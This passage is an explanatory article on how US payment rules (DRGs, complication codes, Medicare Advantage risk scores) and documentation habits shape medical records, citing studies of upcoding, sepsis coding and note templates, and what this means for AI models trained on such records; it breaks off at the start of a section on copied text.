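# How billing-driven medical records shape what medical AI models learn

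## How a medical visit becomes a bill and then training data

In the United States, clinicians use medical records to keep track of a patient's illness and treatment, and hospitals, doctors and insurers use them to work out who owes how much to whom. Researchers and companies now also train artificial intelligence (AI) models on these records to predict disease, draft notes or assign billing codes. Because payment depends on what the records contain, the people who write them have reasons to record some things more fully than others, and a model trained on them may learn billing habits along with medicine. Other countries also tie money to records, though usually more loosely. British family doctors, for example, earn part of their pay by showing through their records that they have met performance targets.

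### From the bedside to the claim

Suppose a 74-year-old woman with a weak heart and normal blood pressure comes to hospital with a fever and a cough. A doctor examines her, sees pneumonia on the chest X-ray, starts an antibiotic and admits her. Monitors and laboratory systems add temperatures, blood results and drug doses to her record. Clinicians write the rest in an admission note, daily progress notes and a discharge summary, sometimes starting from a draft by an AI scribe, which is software that listens to the visit. The hospital may bill only for diagnoses entered by the clinicians who treat her.

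Doctors record selectively even when no payment is at stake. *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* (Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney, 2021) analysed 408 consultations between 34 British general practitioners and actors who played patients from a script. Each script contained between 34 and 56 facts that a doctor could have drawn out. With their ordinary software, the doctors recorded about 12 items per consultation, and 71% of those items related to the diagnosis they had settled on. With software that suggested other diagnoses and made coding easier, they recorded about 16 items, and the share fell to 63%. Billing therefore influences a record that is already incomplete and leans toward the doctor's conclusion.

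Many hospitals run clinical documentation improvement (CDI) programmes, whose staff, often nurses, look for conditions that the notes omit or describe vaguely. They may review the woman's chart while she is still on the ward. If the notes mention "heart failure" and a drug that drains fluid, a CDI specialist may send the doctor a query asking what type of heart failure it is and whether it is acute. The specialist cannot enter a diagnosis, and the doctor can agree, disagree or not respond. An answer that adds a diagnosis becomes part of the record, but research copies seldom show that a query prompted it.

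After discharge, a medical coder takes over. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that coders review the clinical summary and other documents and assign standardised codes for the diagnoses and services, often with software that suggests codes. The diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The coder chooses a principal diagnosis, the condition chiefly responsible for the admission, and lists the others as secondary. A coder may not infer a disease from a laboratory value; a clinician must have named it. American rules for hospital stays give a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge the same code as a confirmed one, so the woman's pneumonia would get the same code whether or not her doctor was sure. Coders of office visits must leave such uncertain diagnoses out.

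Software then sorts the coded stay into a diagnosis-related group (DRG), the category that fixes the payment, and the hospital sends the claim to the insurer. The hospital finalises its codes when it bills, usually within days or weeks of discharge, but they can still change. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, gives the hospital 60 days from the first payment notice to request a higher-paying DRG. Insurers can dispute the codes before or after paying, and auditors can reopen a claim years later.

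### The price of a secondary diagnosis

DRG assignment has a simple formal structure, which *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a paper from the Mayo Clinic and the University of Illinois, sets out as two functions:

- (principal diagnosis, procedure, CC, MCC) = h(clinical documents)
- DRG = f(principal diagnosis, procedure, CC, MCC)

A CC is a complication or comorbidity, a secondary diagnosis that can move the stay into a better-paid DRG. An MCC is a major CC, and usually moves the stay into a DRG that pays even more. The function f is a published table, so only h requires judgement. In that step, people read the notes and decide what the patient had, and it is the only step that billing can influence.

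The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, publishes the definitions of the diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) used to classify hospital stays. For pneumonia, the *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* assigns DRG 193 to a stay with a major complication or comorbidity (MCC), DRG 194 to a stay with a complication or comorbidity (CC) but no MCC, and DRG 195 to a stay with neither. The current edition, v44.0, keeps the same arrangement. These are three of the system's 768 DRGs this year, according to the *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates* from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers.

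Each DRG has a relative weight, which ACDIS's *Q&A*, from the professional association of CDI specialists, explains as an estimate of the hospital resources that such a stay uses relative to others. Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate:

payment = base rate × relative weight

The table applies this to pneumonia in fiscal year 2026, which covered discharges from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The weights and average stays come from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital*, a state copy of the final federal figures. The base operating rate of $6,752.61 comes from the Illinois hospital association's (IHA) summary, *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026).

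| Secondary diagnoses on the pneumonia claim | DRG | Weight | Payment before adjustments | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CC or MCC | 195 | 0.6285 | $4,244 | 2.7 days |
| A CC, no MCC | 194 | 0.8059 | $5,442 | 3.4 days |
| An MCC | 193 | 1.3144 | $8,876 | 4.9 days |

The wording of the woman's heart diagnosis can place her in any of the three rows. "Heart failure" without further detail is neither a CC nor an MCC. "Chronic systolic heart failure" is a CC. "Acute on chronic systolic heart failure", meaning a long-standing weakness that has suddenly worsened, is an MCC and brings more than twice the payment that "heart failure" alone would. A second MCC adds nothing to the payment, so the financial reason to look for another diagnosis is strong until the first MCC is found and then largely disappears.

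The higher payment has a medical basis. Pneumonia patients with an MCC stay nearly twice as long on average as those without a CC or MCC, and they cost more to treat. But Medicare pays by category, not by the day, so the hospital ordinarily receives the same amount for a patient whose codes place her in DRG 193 whether she stays three days or six.

HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) describes several further adjustments. Medicare scales 62% or 66% of the base rate by an index of local wages. Higher local wages therefore raise all three pneumonia payments by the same proportion. For exceptionally costly cases, Medicare also pays 80% of the costs above a threshold, which in fiscal 2026 was the ordinary payment plus $40,397. It adds a separate, smaller payment for buildings and equipment, then deducts 2% under a standing budget cut. Fiscal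 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, has new weights and a slightly higher base rate. That rate was $6,848.98 in the August rule, according to IHA, before CMS issued corrections in late September (*FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page*, 2026).

CMS also revises the lists of CCs and MCCs every year, not always because of changes in medicine. For fiscal 2027 it removed homelessness and inadequate housing from the CC list, according to *CC/MCC changes in 2027 IPPS final rule* by Norwood, a firm in the CDI business. Norwood tells coders to keep reporting both, but as CCs they can raise the payment only for discharges through 30 September 2026. CMS also updates the weights, and IHA notes that it used fiscal 2025 claims to set those for fiscal 2027. If hospitals across the country began to code milder cases as MCCs, the average cost of an MCC stay would fall, and its weight would tend to fall about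 two years later.

### Visit levels and risk adjustment

For an office visit, the doctor instead bills a visit level, called an evaluation and management (E/M) code, and higher levels pay more. Since 2021, doctors have been able to choose the level by the total time they spent on the patient that day or by the complexity of their medical decisions. Complexity depends on the number and seriousness of the problems, the amount of information the doctor reviewed and the risk of the treatment. For a returning patient, 20 minutes supports code 99213 and 30 minutes supports the better-paid 99214. A doctor who bills by complexity needs a note that documents it, so the incentive affects the note's text as much as the list of diagnoses.

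Risk adjustment affects how much an insurer receives for covering a person. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, the government pays an insurer a monthly sum for each member, multiplied by a risk score. The score depends on age, sex and the diagnoses that clinicians recorded in the previous year. It is meant to stop insurers from profiting simply by enrolling healthy people. It also makes each qualifying diagnosis worth money, but only if someone records it again every year, even when the condition is permanent, such as an amputated leg. While DRGs reward one serious secondary diagnosis per stay, many different conditions can add to a risk score, so a long list of chronic illnesses is valuable if it is renewed regularly.

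### Sicker patients, fuller notes and unsupported codes

The share of a hospital's pneumonia stays in DRG 193 can rise from one year to the next for different reasons that look identical on the claims. Its patients may be sicker, perhaps after a bad influenza season. Its doctors may, with good reason, have begun to write "acute on chronic systolic heart failure" where they used to write "heart failure" for the same kind of patient. Or its claims may include acute heart failure for patients whose hearts were no worse than usual.

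Coding intensity is the number and severity of recorded diagnoses, or the billed levels, for patients in a given true state of health. If patients become sicker, average recorded severity rises but coding intensity does not change. Recording real conditions more fully raises coding intensity, and so does adding codes that the patient's condition does not support. Recording an unsupported code that pays more is usually called upcoding, whether it results from fraud, an honest mistake or a generous reading of a borderline case.

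Each cause of the growth in recorded severity affects a model differently. If the patients are sicker, the codes are as accurate as before. If the notes have become fuller, this year's codes are better than last year's, and a model trained on both years may treat better paperwork as a change in disease. Unsupported codes are wrong, and a model that reproduces them will be wrong in the same direction. The share of the growth due to each cause has to be measured, and it differs by payment system.

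Insurers have the opposite incentive when they review a hospital's claim. If a reviewer decides that the woman's heart failure was chronic, not acute, her stay moves from DRG 193 to DRG 194, and the insurer pays $3,434 less at Medicare's base rate. The insurer may also deny the whole claim by arguing that she did not need to be admitted. A Medicare Advantage insurer earns more from the government if her recorded illnesses are severe, but pays the hospital less if they are mild. A denial or reduced payment therefore does not prove that the hospital's code was wrong.

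### What a model receives

When the hospital sends out the claim, a copy of the codes stays in its systems beside the notes and test results, and researchers often work from that copy. Much of the research on medical AI relies on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The database is free to qualified researchers. It contains laboratory results, drug orders, clinical notes and the ICD and DRG codes that the hospital billed, but not the insurers' later decisions. Coders assigned the diagnosis codes after the patient had left, and each code applies to the whole stay rather than to a particular hour. Because the records come from a single hospital, models trained on them also learn from that hospital's documentation habits.

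Before training, researchers alter the record again by choosing which stays to include, which parts of the notes to keep and how to reconcile codes from different years. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* uses 236,192 MIMIC-IV stays for training and 26,244 for testing. It keeps only the "brief hospital course" section of each discharge summary and converts every DRG to version 34 of the Medicare rules, which dates from fiscal 2017.

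A record can set the target of training in three ways. It can supply a label, which is the answer the model learns to predict. If x is the text of the woman's stay and y is the billed code, DRG 193, training raises p(y | x), the probability the model assigns to that code given the text. A record can also supply material to imitate, and the model then learns to predict each word or event from those before it. If her doctor wrote "acute on chronic" after a query, a model that imitates the summary learns to write the phrase in similar places, even if its training data contains no bills. Finally, a record can supply a reward, which is a score for answers the model produces itself, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

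The Mayo and Illinois project shows how easily one set of billed codes can fill all these roles. An earlier model, DRG-LLaMA, had used the codes as labels for a classifier. The Mayo and Illinois project gave a language model the records together with the billed DRGs, had it write out reasoning that led to each DRG, and trained its own model to imitate that reasoning. It then rewarded the model for reaching the billed DRG, and some versions of the reward also considered the principal diagnosis and the CC or MCC status. The reward doesn't include dollar amounts, so payment can influence the model only through the codes and the notes.

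Here, saying that a model "pursues" a billing objective means only that training pushes its outputs toward what the hospital billed or what would get paid. This can happen even if the model has no representation of money. Whether the push ever amounts to a goal is an open question, discussed later.

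## How payment rules change the diagnoses that are recorded

Claims alone cannot show whether recorded severity rose because of sicker patients, fuller notes or unsupported codes. To isolate the effect of payment, economists study cases, several of them from Medicare, in which the payment for a diagnosis changed but the disease did not, or in which people with similar illnesses moved from one payment system to another.

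### Hospital stays

In 1988, Medicare changed how it assigned patients to diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), the categories that determine hospital payments. About 40% of DRGs then came in pairs, according to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The better-paid DRG in each pair was for patients who had complications or were at least 70 years old, and the other was for younger patients without complications. Analysis suggested that patients without complications cost about the same to treat at any age, so Medicare dropped the age criterion and recalculated the prices. Older patients without complications moved to the lower-paid DRGs. Prices rose by 11% on average in the better-paid DRGs and fell by 6% in the lower-paid ones, although the patients themselves had not changed.

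*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) examined a 20% sample of Medicare stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals moved patients into better-paid diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), and did so most where the price gap between DRGs had widened most. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Dafny found little evidence that admissions, lengths of stay or intensive-care days rose in the same DRGs, as they should have if hospitals had been attracting sicker patients or treating them more intensively. In the working paper, Dafny estimated the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year.

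Payment clearly affected which codes hospitals recorded. It is harder to tell whether the new codes were false, because Dafny used claims rather than patient charts. Before 1988, a complication did not change the payment for a 74-year-old, whose age already put her in the better-paid DRG. After the reform, the hospital lost money if it didn't record the complication. Some of the complications that appeared on claims after the reform were probably real ones that coders had previously had no reason to list.

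Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, tried to tell false codes from fuller ones. They wrote the share of patients in the better-paid DRG as a sum:

share in top DRG = (unqualified patients coded up + qualified patients coded fully) ÷ all patients

The researchers called coding unqualified patients into the top DRG "bill inflation". Hospitals can also fail to code qualified patients into it because finding and documenting a secondary diagnosis takes work, which the researchers called "costly coding". A higher price for the top DRG leads hospitals to code more patients from both groups into it, so price changes alone cannot separate the two effects. The researchers therefore looked for something that made documentation easier or harder.

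A study of every Medicare hospital claim from 2005 to 2009 examined how another Medicare reform affected coding. Until October 2007, a chronic disease was enough to count as a complication or comorbidity (CC). After that, it generally took a new acute illness or an acute flare-up of a chronic one. Under the old criteria, 77.7% of 2006 admissions had a CC. Under the new criteria, only 40.3% of the same admissions had a CC or a major CC (MCC). Because the new rules demanded more specific documentation, hospitals with electronic medical records should have adapted more easily. The researchers compared 1,696 hospitals that had electronic records by 2006 with 325 that still had none in 2009. After the reform, the share of top codes at the hospitals with electronic records rose by 1.64 percentage points relative to the others. The increase came entirely from medical stays. The share fell in surgical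 stays, which is consistent with surgeons using these systems less. The number of diagnoses per patient and the distance patients travelled did not jump at the reform, so an influx of sicker patients is an unlikely explanation.

Price had a smaller effect than the 1988 episode might suggest. Before the 2007 reform, each additional unit of difference in relative weight between the lower and upper DRG was associated with a 0.61 percentage point increase in the share of patients given the top code, or about six more patients per thousand. One unit equals a full base payment, about $6,750 at fiscal 2026 rates, and exceeds the gap between the lowest and highest pneumonia DRGs. After the reform, a larger difference in weight was no longer associated with more top codes.

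In the 2019 version of their paper, Gowrisankaran and colleagues call their evidence contrary to bill inflation. In a revised version, they estimate the effect of electronic records at 1.25 points immediately after the reform and conclude more mildly that hospitals seem to have based their coding less on revenue from then on. The milder conclusion is safer because electronic records could in principle also make unsupported codes easier to document, and because the hospitals that had them were more than twice as large as those that did not.

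Recorded severity kept rising after the period these data cover. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) examined 37.9 million discharges from 553 hospitals in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Between 2011 and 2019, stays at the highest severity level rose 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. The average length of stay remained at 4.9 days.

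To estimate what would have happened without a change in coding, the researchers fitted an equation to the 2011 discharges in each family of DRGs, such as the three for pneumonia. The equation predicted the chance of a top-severity code from the hospital and the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, insurer, earlier illnesses and length of stay. They then applied it to patients from later years. They estimated that with the coding habits of 2011, the patients of 2019 would have had 19.4 top-severity stays per 1,000 residents, 13% more than in 2011. The actual rate was 4.8 per 1,000 higher than this estimate, and the difference makes up about two-thirds of the growth since 2011. Because the United States adopted a new edition of the ICD in October 2015, the researchers fitted a second equation to 2016 data for the later years and assumed that upcoding did not change between 2015 and 2016.

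Crespin and colleagues call the unexplained part upcoding, a term they define to include accurate coding that is merely more thorough. Their data contain no laboratory results or notes, so they cannot tell a fuller record from an unsupported one. They also cannot see illness that never reached the discharge data, so they describe two-thirds as an upper bound. But the estimate could also be too low. Their measure of earlier illness comes from recorded diagnoses, and it rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by 19% between 2016 and 2019. If coders were listing chronic conditions more fully, the equation would have counted part of the coding change as sicker patients. The upper bound holds only if coders recorded those conditions as consistently at the end of the period as at the start.

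Deliberate fraud probably accounts for a small part of the change in coding. Crespin and colleagues estimate that the change brought hospitals $14.6 billion in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare. They cite an estimate by Joiner and colleagues that fraudulent upcoding of the kind Medicare's error testing detects cost about $650 million a year in the same decade.

The growth was concentrated in a few conditions. By 2019, 27% of heart failure stays and 16% of pneumonia stays had a top-severity code that the 2011 equation did not predict. Acute respiratory failure with low oxygen was recorded for 9.0% of pneumonia stays in 2016 and 16.7% in 2019. Over the same period, the share of heart failure stays with "acute on chronic diastolic heart failure" as a secondary diagnosis rose from 2.7% to 20.6%.

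A coding rule probably accounts for part of that last jump. From October 2016, official guidelines required coders to presume that high blood pressure caused heart failure in a patient who had both. Coders then listed hypertensive heart disease first on the claim and the type of heart failure as a secondary diagnosis, so the heart failure could count as an MCC even if neither the patient's condition nor the doctor's note had changed.

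### Medicare Advantage

Traditional Medicare pays most doctors by the service, so they have little reason to list every chronic illness. Medicare Advantage insurers have a strong reason to want these illnesses listed, because recorded diagnoses can raise their payments. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. His insurer received $6,726 for the year based on his age and sex, plus $1,284 for uncomplicated diabetes. If a clinician also recorded vascular disease, the insurer received another $3,620.

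A direct comparison of recorded diagnoses in the two systems could mislead, because healthier people may prefer one of them. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by averaging the risk scores of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever system they had chosen. Let m be the share of the county in Medicare Advantage, R the average score that traditional Medicare would record for the whole county, and δ the fraction by which private insurers' scores exceed it for the same people. Then, roughly,

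recorded county average = R × (1 + δm)

When people switch to a private insurer, the private share of a county's enrolment (m) rises, but the underlying average risk (R) stays the same because the same people still live there. If m goes from 20% to 30% and private insurers record scores 6% higher for the same people (δ), the county's recorded average rises by about 0.6%. Whether the healthy or the sick switched matters little, since both remain in the average. Geruso and Layton applied this reasoning to the years between 2006 and 2011, when private enrolment grew quickly and at different rates across counties. They also checked the timing. Scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses, so a shift in enrolment should affect the average only after a year, and the rise came with that delay. According to MedPAC's summary, scores grew about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first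 year after people joined a private plan and about 2% faster in the second. The estimate would be biased if counties' residents tended to become sicker just as more of them joined private plans.

MedPAC uses a simpler method, comparing private insurers' Medicare enrollees with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status. It attributes the whole remaining difference in scores to coding. By this method, private insurers' enrollees scored 17% higher in 2023 and 14% higher in 2024, and MedPAC projects a difference of about 10% for 2026. CMS already reduces every private insurer's scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum. MedPAC estimates that the excess left after this cut will cost $22 billion in 2026.

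Since 2024 CMS has been phasing in a new risk model, V28, which drops or limits payment for conditions that private insurers coded much more often than traditional Medicare did. MedPAC puts the 2024 gap under the old model at about 18%, slightly higher than the year before, so the fall from 17% to 10% does not mean that insurers have begun to record fewer diagnoses. Medicare no longer pays for some of the extra codes, but they remain in the records.

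The size of the gap is in dispute. *MedPAC - with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that found a gap of only 1.5% to 2%. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's, 2026) also reports that CMS leaders released estimates at odds with MedPAC's. If private insurers' members are sicker than their age, sex and Medicaid status suggest, MedPAC's method counts that extra illness as coding, a limitation MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a June analysis. But other methods also give large figures. MedPAC cites Curto and colleagues, who controlled for differences in mortality and found a gap of 8.4% in 2014, and Jacobs and Layton, who followed people switching from traditional Medicare and found 18.6% in 2021. A gap near 2% would be hard to reconcile with these results.

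The excess varies by condition. A 2025 study by Kronick and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, found that obesity appeared 96% more often in private insurers' payment data than in traditional Medicare's, and moderate (stage 3) chronic kidney disease 56% more often. Yet when Oseran and colleagues estimated how common such conditions actually were, partly from laboratory results, they found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among private insurers' members, although diabetes was. The coding gap for diabetes is in severity. Private insurers recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often.

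Neither system's codes are a reliable count of who is ill. Twice as many obesity codes could mean that insurers record obesity in people who do not have it, or that doctors in traditional Medicare leave it out half the time. Omission probably explains much of the difference, because obesity is easy to measure and often missing from claims. Coding intensity measures the difference between the two systems' records, and the true rate of illness may be between the two recorded rates, above both or below both.

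### Diagnoses from chart reviews and home visits

Insurers gather many of their extra diagnoses outside ordinary treatment. In a chart review, staff or contractors search a member's old records for conditions missing from claims. In a health risk assessment, a clinician interviews and examines the member, often at home, and lists conditions but usually does not treat them. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation that works on health costs, cites a MedPAC finding that the two practices account for about half of private insurers' coding intensity. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2024 that insurers received $7.5 billion in 2023 for diagnoses recorded in 2022 only in health risk assessments and chart reviews linked to them.

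A diagnosis recorded only at a home visit may still be correct. But if a man's record lists vascular disease from one such visit and no later prescription, scan or specialist appointment for it, it is hard to tell whether the illness was neglected or the diagnosis was wrong.

The payment rules for these diagnoses change on 1 January 2027. Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), diagnoses from audio-only visits and "unlinked" chart reviews will no longer count toward the risk score. A chart review is unlinked if the insurer has not tied it to a particular visit or service. Unlinked diagnoses will still count for people who change insurers. The exclusions do not cover in-person home assessments or linked chart reviews. Insurers may still submit unlinked diagnoses, so the data will continue to contain them.

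CMS expects the exclusion to lower payments by 1.53% on average. It also expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5% in the same year, which would more than cancel the saving. In a comment on the draft rules, Brookings (2026) pointed out that insurers might recapture many of the excluded diagnoses in other ways, such as by linking a chart review to a visit or asking a clinician to record the condition at the next one. The same illness would then enter the data from a different source, with a later date, and would look more like it came from clinical care.

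UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has faced accusations that its home-visit programme, HouseCalls, generates false diagnoses to raise its Medicare income. In July 2026 the company released the results of an external audit. Parduhn (2026) reported in *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported by medical data* that, according to the company, patients' medical records supported almost 97% of the diagnoses from HouseCalls visits.

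"Supported" here means that the medical record contains evidence for the diagnosis. Federal audits that sample charts use a similar test. It is a reasonable way to detect invented diagnoses, and a rate near 97%, if accurate, is evidence against the claim that HouseCalls invents them on a large scale. But support in the record does not show that the condition needed treatment or that anyone treated it. A nurse who finds a weak pulse in a man's foot can document vascular disease well enough to support the code, even if his care doesn't change.

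The audit result is also compatible with high coding intensity. Even if every diagnosis an insurer recorded had support, its members' scores would still be well above those of similar people in traditional Medicare if doctors there never wrote down the same mild conditions. MedPAC is addressing how much more insurers record, while UnitedHealth is addressing whether the record supports it. For anyone using a code as a sign of illness, the gap between documented and treated disease matters at least as much as either question.

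### Infections that cost the hospital money

Payment rules can also reduce how much illness is recorded. Since October 2008, Medicare has withheld the extra payment for certain complications that patients acquire in hospital, such as a urinary infection from a catheter. The claim must state whether each of these conditions was present on admission. If it was, it can still raise the payment like any other secondary diagnosis. A hospital can therefore avoid losing the payment by reporting the infection but misstating when it began.

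*Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, published in *Management Science*, tries to measure this by comparing infection reports across American states, which differ in how strictly they make hospitals report adverse events. Stricter rules should have little effect on how many patients arrive already infected. If hospitals under strict rules report fewer infections as present on admission and more as acquired in hospital, then hospitals under weaker rules are probably relabelling some hospital-acquired infections as present on admission. The paper conservatively estimates that about 10,000 of the 60,000 infections a year that Medicare paid for as present on admission had begun in hospital, at a cost of $200 million. The researchers add that some of the misreporting may be unintentional. The estimate is statistical and does not identify which individual charts are wrong.

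Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied the same penalties in their 2019 paper. After the penalties began, hospitals with electronic records reported more of the listed conditions as hospital-acquired than other hospitals did, by about 2.1 percentage points. Because this reporting cost the hospitals money, the researchers read it as evidence of better documentation rather than bill inflation. Their result compares two groups of hospitals, so it doesn't contradict *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, which concerns the overall amount of misreporting. Hospitals with electronic records could report more honestly than the rest while many infections were still misreported.

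Their figures also show how much paperwork alone can change a recorded rate. Among hospital stays with one of the listed conditions, the share with no usable entry for present on admission fell from 59.4% in 2008 to 8.2% in 2009, as hospitals got used to the new field. The share recorded as hospital-acquired rose from 4.5% to 8.4%, probably in large part because staff had started filling in the field.

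### Sepsis in claims and in clinical data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It is one of the few conditions for which researchers have compared trends in diagnosis codes with trends in clinical measurements on a large scale. No single test is decisive, so a doctor has to judge whether a patient with an infection and, say, worsening kidney function has sepsis or an infection and a separate kidney problem. Money has long been at stake in that judgment. A medical resident whom Dafny interviewed recalled that coding staff had asked her to change a diagnosis of urinary tract infection to septicaemia, an older term for infection in the blood, because the hospital needed the money.

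*Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data* (Rhee and colleagues, 2017) used electronic records from 409 hospitals to compare sepsis counts based on clinical data with counts based on billing codes. The clinical definition, which used no diagnosis codes, required blood cultures, several days of antibiotics, and signs of organ failure at about the same time, such as the use of a ventilator, drugs to raise blood pressure or a sharp change in laboratory values.

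| Measure of sepsis, 2009–2014 | Change in cases per year | Change in hospital death rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | +10.3% | −7.0% |
| Clinical criteria | +0.6% (not statistically significant) | −3.3% |

Sepsis recorded in billing codes rose by 10.3% a year, a rate that would increase it by about 63% in five years, while sepsis identified by clinical criteria hardly changed. Death rates for the two measures also diverged. As hospitals gave the code to milder cases, the average coded patient became more likely to survive, so treatment appeared to improve faster than it had.

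Rhee and colleagues also had clinicians review 510 charts as a reference standard, and the results make it doubtful that hospitals were inventing sepsis. Billing codes identified only about 32% of the true cases, against about 70% for the clinical criteria, but roughly three-quarters of the coded cases were genuine. Because the claims missed so many real cases, a rise in codes could make the claims more accurate. The study shows that the codes changed much faster than the disease, but it was not designed to isolate the effect of payment, and campaigns for earlier recognition of sepsis were also under way in these years. The clinical criteria are also imperfect, since a hospital that orders more blood cultures will find more patients who qualify.

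### Birth weights in Germany

German birth-weight records provide evidence from outside the United States, and birth weight should leave little room for judgement. When German hospitals moved to payment by DRG in 2003, the payment for a premature baby began to depend partly on birth weight, with a jump at each of eight thresholds. A hospital could be paid considerably more for a baby just under a threshold than for one just above it.

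Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, compared recorded birth weights before and after the payment system changed. Under the new system, too many babies had recorded weights just below the payment thresholds, especially where the jump in payment was large and in hospitals that went on to treat the baby themselves. Jürges and Köberlein estimate that hospitals moved at least 12,000 premature babies into a lower weight class and gained more than €100 million. The causal case here is stronger than in most of the American studies, because there is no reason for true weights to cluster just below a payment threshold, and the clustering began with the new payment system. Fuller documentation cannot explain the clustering, because every baby already had a recorded weight.

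The recorded weights also depended on the babies' health. Staff were less likely to lower the recorded weight of a baby with poor chances of survival and more likely to do so for one who would be expensive to treat. The errors therefore contained some medical information, and a model could learn from them that a recorded weight just below a threshold predicts costly care.

### The most exposed diagnoses

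The diagnoses that changed most in these studies, such as "acute on chronic" heart failure and acute respiratory failure, tend to have criteria loose enough that two competent doctors could disagree about whether a patient has the condition. A pneumonia patient whose oxygen is slightly low will get oxygen by mask whether or not her doctor calls it respiratory failure, but that diagnosis can turn a plain pneumonia stay into one with an MCC. When a label changes the payment but not the treatment, the rest of the chart will contain little evidence against it.

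A heart attack treated with a stent is much harder to add falsely to a record, because the blood results, images of the arteries, operation note and usually months of medication would be conspicuously missing. Chronic conditions used in risk adjustment often leave far less evidence. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* describes V28 as an attempt to address this by reclassifying commonly coded diagnoses that led to higher payments without a corresponding increase in care. CMS removed angina, a type of chest pain, from the payment model. Insurers with the most intensive coding had recorded it two and a half times as often as traditional Medicare. CMS also set the same payment for all levels of diabetes severity, so an insurer no longer gains from recording a complication as diabetic.

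Payment rules can also affect diagnoses with objective criteria, however. Birth weight and obesity can be checked with a scale, yet birth weights in the German records clustered below the payment thresholds, and recorded obesity differs by a factor of almost two between parts of Medicare. German staff could slightly lower a recorded weight that nobody was likely to check. Doctors often leave obesity out of Medicare records, so the recorded rate can rise substantially when recording it pays.

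How much payment rules affect a code also depends on the date and the payer. An angina diagnosis raised payments to Medicare Advantage insurers until CMS removed it from the risk-adjustment model, and reporting a hospital-acquired infection began to cost hospitals money only in 2008. The same code can therefore be fairly reliable in one year's records and much less reliable in another's, so a researcher using it as a label needs to know which payment rules applied at the time.

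## How payment rules change the wording of clinical notes

Payment rules also affect the free text of the record, which language models read directly. For about 25 years, Medicare's payment for a visit depended partly on how many items the doctor documented. Under its 1995 guidelines, a top-level emergency visit required the doctor to examine at least eight organ systems and ask about symptoms in at least ten, which is called a "review of systems". The minimum counts ended for office visits in 2021 and for emergency visits in 2023. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, a study of the 2023 change, describes the old standards as encouraging copying and "rote box-checking".

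### Templates and examination findings

Record software made the counts easy to meet. With a click, a doctor can insert a template that lists a normal finding for each organ (lungs clear, abdomen soft, no swelling of the legs) and then change the entries for anything abnormal. If the doctor leaves in the line for an organ that nobody examined, the note still reports it as normal. Templates also import medication lists and test results. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) used software logs to trace how text entered the notes at a teaching hospital in Oregon. In 2018, templates supplied 56% of the text in the average outpatient note, copying supplied 15%, and staff typed the other 29%.

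In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) measured how closely such text matches events. Observers with audio recorders followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time. In the typical note, the doctor claimed to have reviewed symptoms in 14 body systems, but the recording supported five. More than half of the notes stated that all other systems were negative, a shorthand that Medicare's guidelines expressly allowed. Even without counting that statement, the recordings confirmed only 54% of the systems listed. Observers confirmed 53% of the examination entries they could check.

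Most of the unsupported entries were for parts of the examination that had little to do with the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal or urinary symptoms, observers failed to confirm 5% of the recorded abdominal and genital examinations but 82% of the recorded ear, nose and throat examinations.

Doctors who padded their notes to meet a count would produce this pattern, and the median note listed eight examined systems, the threshold for a top-level visit. But Berdahl and colleagues did not collect billing levels, and doctors who used a template out of habit would produce the same pattern. The sample was also small and came from one training programme, and most of the observers were students, who may have missed some of what the doctors did.

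### Copied text and longer notes

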